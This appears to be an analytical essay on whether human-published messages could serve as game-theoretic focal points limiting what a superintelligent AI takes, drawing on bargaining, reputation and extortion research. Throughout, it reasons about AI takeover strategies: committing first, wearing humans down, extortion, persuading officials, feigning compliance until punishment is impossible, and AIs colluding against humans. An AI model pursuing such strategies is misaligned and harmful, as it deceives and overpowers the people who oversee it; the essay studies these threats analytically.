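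Leaving humans a small reserve would require the least of a powerful AI, but "small" doesn't specify an amount. A request for 1 per cent of all resources would invite a counteroffer of 0.1 per cent. The post *Don't settle for less than 3 galaxies* doesn't explain why the number should be three. "The Earth for humans" is better because the planet has an obvious boundary and no other place has the same connection to people.

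Reserving the planet for humans would not be enough to protect them, because an AI could leave the whole planet alone and still surround the Sun with so many solar collectors that the Earth froze. Adding "and the sunlight that reaches it" would close this gap without introducing a number, and the AI would give up about one part in two billion of the Sun's output.

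## Whether a capable AI would simply choose the outcome it prefers

If a message reserved the Earth and its sunlight for humans, an AI might accept that outcome but probably would not have picked it. The most natural objection to using such messages as focal points is that a far more capable AI might aim for another outcome that it likes better and that would hold just as well, leaving humans to go along with it.

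The best-known arguments that a capable AI would simply choose the outcome it prefers come from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at MIRI. They are arguing against bargaining with a superintelligence, not against focal points, but much of what they say applies to both. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence could leave Earth its sunlight and give up almost nothing. He compares asking for it to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't pay unless he wants to, or gets something in return that he couldn't buy more cheaply elsewhere.

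Soares makes a related argument in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He argues that an AI that sees other agents' choices as linked to its own would still exploit anyone whose behaviour didn't depend on what it did, contrary to some people's hope that seeing this link would make it cooperate with humans. It would defect in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will do the same thing either way.

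A published message is much like that rock. An opponent that never responds is easy to exploit in a prisoner's dilemma, but in hawk/dove the AI can't pressure it into yielding. If the rock is marked "insist", the AI gets −1 by insisting and 0 by yielding, so it should yield. The objection therefore works only if the AI could change what humans would do. Soares thinks it could. Each time his imagined critic suggests a way to bargain with a captive AI, he answers that the AI would hack through the humans "like butter".

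### How sure the AI would have to be

The table puts humans and an AI in a Battle of the Sexes, with the AI's payoff first.

| | Humans aim for the message's outcome | Humans aim for the AI's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| **AI aims for the message's outcome** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **AI aims for its favourite** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the AI thinks humans will hold to the message with probability *q*, its expected payoff is *q* from following the message and 3(1 − *q*) from aiming for its favourite, so it should follow the message only if *q* is above 75 per cent. More generally, if its favourite is worth *a* and the message's outcome is worth *b*, the threshold is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Humans should hold to the message as long as they think the AI is more than 25 per cent likely to follow it.

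If the AI thinks humans are 80 per cent likely to hold to the message, it averages 0.8 by following it and 0.6 by aiming for its favourite, so it does better by following the message despite preferring another outcome. Schelling made the same point about people. In his example, as Isoni and colleagues describe it, two army commanders might both stop at a river even though this leaves one of them with more land. The commander with less land sees that his enemy expects him to stop there and that marching on would mean a battle, so he has no choice but to accept, however clever he is.

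The AI's preference matters less when it would give up less by following the message. If the message would leave it with 99 per cent of what it would get from its favourite outcome, the threshold is 50.3 per cent, and in Yudkowsky's sunlight example it is barely above 50 per cent. Arnault has no reason to give a stranger $77, but he would have one if they would both lose everything unless they separately named the same way to divide his money. The threshold also falls if a mismatch would harm the AI. If the AI would lose 10 from any mismatch in the game above, instead of getting 0, it should follow the message when *q* is above 54 per cent.

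*q* may still be too low. Small differences in payoffs badly disrupted coordination among people, and an AI that knew this would have reason for doubt. So the dispute is about which side controls *q*.

### Committing first

An AI could try to get the outcome it prefers by acting before humans do. It might send machines that it can't call back to build on land the message assigned to humans. If humans can see this, they do best to accept it, because accepting gives them a payoff of 1 and resisting gives them 0. The AI gains this first-mover advantage by giving up a choice, which doesn't take any special intelligence.

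Intelligence may not help an AI get the outcome it prefers if it has no way to bind itself to a plan. If it merely announces that it will never back down, humans can hold firm and point out that it will then have to choose between a payoff of 1 for backing down and 0 for refusing, and a good reasoner would back down. An AI known for revising its plans when the facts change would find it especially hard to convince anyone that it wouldn't revise this one.

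Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar problem with promises in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a young AI offering to share the universe if humans let it become a superintelligence. Even if it could bind itself to the promise, humans couldn't tell its offer from a lie, or from an honest mistake about what it would later want. They compare the humans to someone offered a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so the buyer should pay only if he is more than 80 per cent sure that it works.

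They apply this only to promises, but humans would have the same difficulty with threats. In the game above, humans should give way only if they are more than 75 per cent sure that the AI will insist. If they can't read its mind well enough to trust its promises, its word alone shouldn't convince them that it has committed itself to a threat.

Machines that nobody can recall are better evidence, because humans can inspect them without understanding the AI's mind. But humans can also bind themselves, even before the AI exists, for example by passing laws or building defences around the territory they mean to keep. Soares doubts that they would hold firm. He expects the real decision to release a dangerous AI to come from "some idiotic bureaucratic process" that gives in because competitors are close behind. Both sides might also bind themselves before learning that the other has done so, and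 then neither could avoid a clash.

### Building a reputation for insisting

Even an AI that couldn't bind itself to its preferred outcome might insist on that outcome so often that humans came to expect it to. Economists study this using the example of a chain store that faces one new competitor after another. The store loses money each time it starts a price war, but it gains if the war scares off later competitors.

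*Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains why this seemed paradoxical. If everyone knows the store's payoffs and the number of competitors, the store has no reason to fight the last one, since nobody is left to scare. Fighting the second-last is then also pointless, and so on back to the first. But if competitors see even a small chance that the store is a type that always fights, an ordinary store gains by fighting early. Competitors foresee this and stay out until near the end.

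Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved a much more general result in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. One long-lived player meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once after seeing what happened before. The opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player is committed to the action it would most like to bind itself to. If the long-lived player is patient enough, it gets almost as much in every equilibrium as it would if it could bind itself. Dekel and Farrell (1990) explain in *One sided patience* that it does this by imitating a committed player.

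The game above illustrates the proof. Suppose humans initially think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the AI is incapable of backing down, and they resist only when they think it is less than 75 per cent likely to insist. Each time they resist and it insists, their estimate of the chance that it can't back down rises by more than a third. That estimate can't go above 1, so this can happen at most 24 times. If they had started at one in a million, the limit would be 48.

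At worst, the AI gets nothing from the first 24 disputes and 3 from each one after that. If it values each dispute 99 per cent as much as the one before, this is worth the same as getting 2.36 every time, well above the 1 it would get by following the message. If it values each dispute only 95 per cent as much, the worst case is worth 0.88 per dispute, and the AI may do better to follow the message from the start.

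Some human institutions resemble the short-lived opponents in the theorem. An AI might deal with thousands of companies or towns one at a time, or with officials who care only about their own term in office. But the result is much weaker if humans care about the distant future. Wolitzky shows that it can fail against a patient opponent even when the long-lived player is far more patient. Humans who have resisted a hundred times and never given in know that the AI insists when they resist, but not what it would do if they gave in. If they suspect that it would then demand more, they have a reason to keep resisting however often it insists.

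Reputation can still work between equally patient players in some games. Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer prove this in *Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests* (2005) for games in which the committed player gets its best possible payoff and the other gets the lowest payoff its opponent could hold it to. Hawk/dove meets this condition because an AI that always insists gets 2 and humans get 0, which is the lowest a hostile AI could hold them to. The game with payoffs of 3 and 1 does not, because humans who give way get 1, while a hostile AI could hold them to 0.75.

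The difference arises because patient humans will keep resisting only if they expect something in return later. In hawk/dove, any future good enough to make waiting worthwhile for the AI leaves humans with almost nothing, so they have little reason to hold out. In the milder game, the AI could be well rewarded later and humans could still do fairly well. An AI could therefore find it easier to outlast humans in hawk/dove.

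This proof also requires humans to be unsure about the AI while the AI has no such doubts about them. If officials might be bound by a law, both sides could try to seem committed. Cripps and colleagues conjecture that two such players would fight a war of attrition, in which each holds out until one gives in, showing that it was not committed. Wolitzky says that economists don't understand these games well. In one of his examples, both players want the same outcome and each might be committed to it, yet in one equilibrium both end up with almost nothing.

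The game also has to last long enough for the players to build reputations, and *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that a game that might end permanently may not. If each clash carried a 10 per cent chance of destroying the AI, its chance of surviving 24 clashes would be 8 per cent. If the first serious clash would be a war for survival, the AI could not use a series of disputes to teach humans anything.

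### Whether people give in to extortion

An AI that relied on wearing humans down would also have to account for spite. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested how people respond to a partner that takes more than its share. They used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which can have several equilibria even though a single round has only one.

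In the experiment described in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, first-year biology students played 60 rounds against a computer program without being told what their opponent was. In each round, each player got 30 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 cents and the other player got nothing. The harshest program never cooperated after the student had defected. After the student had cooperated, it cooperated 69 per cent of the time if it had also cooperated in that round, and 54 per cent of the time if it had defected.

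These rules imply that a student who always cooperated would average about 19 cents a round and the program about 37, while a student who always defected would average about 10. Students would earn the most by always cooperating, even though most of the benefit would go to the program, but many refused to cooperate fully. The extortionate programs still earned more than each of their human opponents, but they earned less than generous programs did, because students gave up some of their own money to reduce the extortionate programs' earnings.

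Later experiments make this less reassuring. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) found that extortion did better than generosity when games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. That is closer to a dispute with an AI, although a fixed program can't change its demands as an AI could. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people who tried to extort others succeeded only when extortion was part of an equilibrium. Otherwise, cooperation broke down. In the case considered here, the AI's preferred outcome is an equilibrium, so these results suggest its demands could succeed.

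Unequal power also helps extortioners. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), some players could replace a partner. Those who used this power to extort earned 27.1 cents on average, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't, and their partners earned 16.1 instead of 22.1. An AI that could choose which companies or governments to work with would have similar power.

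Punishment may also fail against someone who cares about coming out ahead. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) describes an experiment in which players could win a €10 bonus for beating their partner. The extortioners did not become more cooperative when their partners punished them, even though they earned less in the game itself than generous players did in games without a bonus. An AI might respond the same way if getting ahead of humans now would help it win a conflict later.

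### A rival message from the AI

A capable AI could write its own proposal, translate it into every language and explain it to each official individually. Even without doing this, it might have an advantage because it would be the most prominent party in the dispute. Isoni and colleagues suggest that if people called the two players "King" and "Duke", the names alone might lead both players to expect the outcome the King prefers.

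They also describe experiments by Cooper and colleagues (1993) in which surprisingly small changes to the game drew attention to one player. In an ordinary Battle of the Sexes, pairs reached the first player's favourite outcome 19 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 63 per cent when the first player could also quit the game for a sum so low that nobody should have wanted it. It was 62 per cent when she chose first but the other player didn't learn her choice.

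If the AI wrote a rival message, neither side would have the advantage of being the only speaker. To win humans over, the AI's text would have to convince them that the AI was less than 25 per cent likely to follow the human message. Suppose the text only lowered their estimate to 50 per cent, and the AI now thought humans were 60 per cent likely to hold to their own message. Both sides would then insist and get nothing, which could be worse for the AI than if it had written no text.

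The AI might instead find terms that both sides prefer to those in the human message. Humans would have no reason to refuse these terms if they could trust the AI to keep them, and the message could still serve as a fallback if talks failed. Schelling thought that such fallbacks could influence negotiations from the start. When talks reach a deadline, neither side can make another offer, and each must guess what the other will do. Negotiators who know which outcome would stand out at that point may settle on it earlier.

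Experiments give this idea only limited support. Isoni and colleagues describe a version of the Bargaining Table in which players could see and change their claims for 90 seconds. The players mainly tried to leave nothing unclaimed, and after that to keep the shares as equal as possible. The layout of the table affected who got the larger share only when several deals were equally good in both respects. If humans and an AI could talk, they might not keep wasteful or lopsided terms just because somebody had written them down first. But an AI might not have the players' preference for equal shares.

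### Choosing among human texts

The AI may not need to write anything if humans have already published what it wants. After Miller and colleagues posted their appeal on LessWrong, another writer responded with a text addressed to the same future AI. The writer argued that every benefit the appeal had promised required only a few thousand humans, whom the AI could keep in a space habitat and control by threatening to shut off life support. The writer also claimed that billions of free humans would never stop trying to regain control.

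People immediately disagreed about which texts should count. One commenter, who had written an earlier letter to a future AI, said they had declared all later messages from other people invalid. They had still endorsed the appeal, but now disowned the reply to it. Another commenter compared this to the command in Deuteronomy not to add to God's words, which did not prevent Christianity, Islam and Mormonism from emerging later.

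An AI could quote the text it liked best, but that would not make humans act on it. Almost nobody is preparing to move into a space habitat because of a forum post, and an AI would be badly mistaken to expect otherwise. Contradictory texts do more harm by splitting the AI's expectations than by letting it choose the one it prefers. Two equally likely limits on a war would split expectations in the same way. If two borders have been published, the AI could be nearly sure that humans will hold to one of them but not sure enough of either to follow it.

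People don't always choose the principle that favours them when two principles conflict. Isoni and colleagues describe an experiment by Mehta and colleagues (1992) in which pairs divided £10 that they could claim only by pooling four aces. When each player held two aces, 95 per cent asked for half the money. When one player held three and the other one, about half still asked for £5. Of the players with one ace, 33 per cent asked for only £2.50, but just 12 per cent of those with three asked for £7.50, while twice as many asked for £6. Isoni and colleagues say that little research has been done on conflicting clues, and that nobody yet knows whether sophisticated players would steer negotiations towards the clues that suit them.

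A single text can also have several readings. The appeal asks an AI to spare humanity, and an AI could claim to have done so by keeping a few thousand people in a habitat. Soares thinks this is a serious problem for any bargain with an AI. In his example, humans ask for half the universe to consist of diamonds. Even after they explain that they mean carbon atoms in a certain arrangement, the AI needs many more details. He thinks asking it to do what is good would be far harder. This ambiguity is another reason for a message to name a physical boundary.

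### Several AIs of similar power

If there were several AIs of similar power, none could impose its favourite outcome. For example, three AIs might each want the largest share. All three would rather accept any common division than fight, but none would want to be the first to give way to a rival. A division described in a human message might appeal to them because it is nobody's favourite, so each AI could accept it without conceding to either of the others.

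*Competition, Reputation, and Market Power* shows that facing several long-lived opponents can severely limit a dominant player's ability to build a reputation, even if that player is very patient. An AI might therefore find it harder to wear down a group of long-lived governments and rival AIs than a single opponent.

But AIs may have better ways to coordinate with each other than reading human texts. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a program called FairBot, which reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even if they are written in different programming languages. Two superintelligences could also build a third that they both trust and gradually hand over power to it. Humans can't take part in such arrangements unless they can understand an AI's mind in similar detail.

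Soares argues that an AI could design its mind so that other superintelligences could confirm it would cooperate with them, while it cheated anyone less perceptive. He also expects rival AIs to underbid humans. If humans asked for half the universe in return for releasing an AI, a rival might offer its help for less.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* questions whether very capable agents would always find a peaceful deal. Both sides in a fight could have done better by agreeing, but they have to choose a strategy before they know everything about each other, and a strategy that makes sense at that point can still lead to a fight. AIs might therefore need a focal point too. That focal point wouldn't have to include humans, since the AIs could copy the borders in a human message and leave out the human share.

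Humans have a stronger bargaining position while some of the AIs don't exist yet. Redwood Research points out that an early AI that can't take over by itself could work with humans or try to help a later AI take over. Humans can already negotiate with the early AI openly, whereas it would have to guess what the later AI would do for it in return. Humans lose this advantage once the later AI exists and can make its own offers.

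### As the gap in capability grows

Most of these replies depend on humans being able to hurt the AI or withhold something it wants. Schelling's commander gives way because he would otherwise have to fight a battle. Once the AI would lose little by fighting, it would follow the message only if it were nearly certain that humans would insist on it. Eventually, the AI's preferred outcome would be the only equilibrium left. Human spite would also stop mattering to an AI that no longer needed anything from people.

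An AI that expected this could follow the message for now while making a fight less damaging. It might build missile defences or encourage humans to disarm, then abandon the terms once nobody could punish it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to European colonists who broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist, though they acknowledge that in some cases the Europeans mostly kept the deal.

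Humans' doubts about the AI's threats may last longer, and even grow, because they would understand a more capable AI less well. They would also have more reason to fear that giving in would lead to further demands. But an AI that could win easily wouldn't need humans to believe its threats, and it wouldn't need to make threats if it could persuade officials to abandon the message. Laws that no single official could suspend might make persuasion harder, though a superintelligence might still find a way around them.

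A message can be useful despite a gap in intelligence. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* argues that people fail to trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them. An offer such as "go over there and we won't kill you" would achieve a lot without requiring advanced concepts. A short human message could be just as easy for a superintelligence to understand. But AI Impacts notes that ants can do many things people can't, while humans may eventually have no abilities that AI lacks.

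Rivalry among AIs is the only obstacle that could stop a single AI from choosing the outcome however weak humans became. If several AIs remained evenly matched, none could impose its preference on the others. They would still need a reason to keep a share for humans in whatever they agreed. If they had already built an arrangement around a human message, reopening it to gain half a billionth of the Sun's output might not seem worth the effort. But AIs that could read each other's code might be able to renegotiate with almost no effort.
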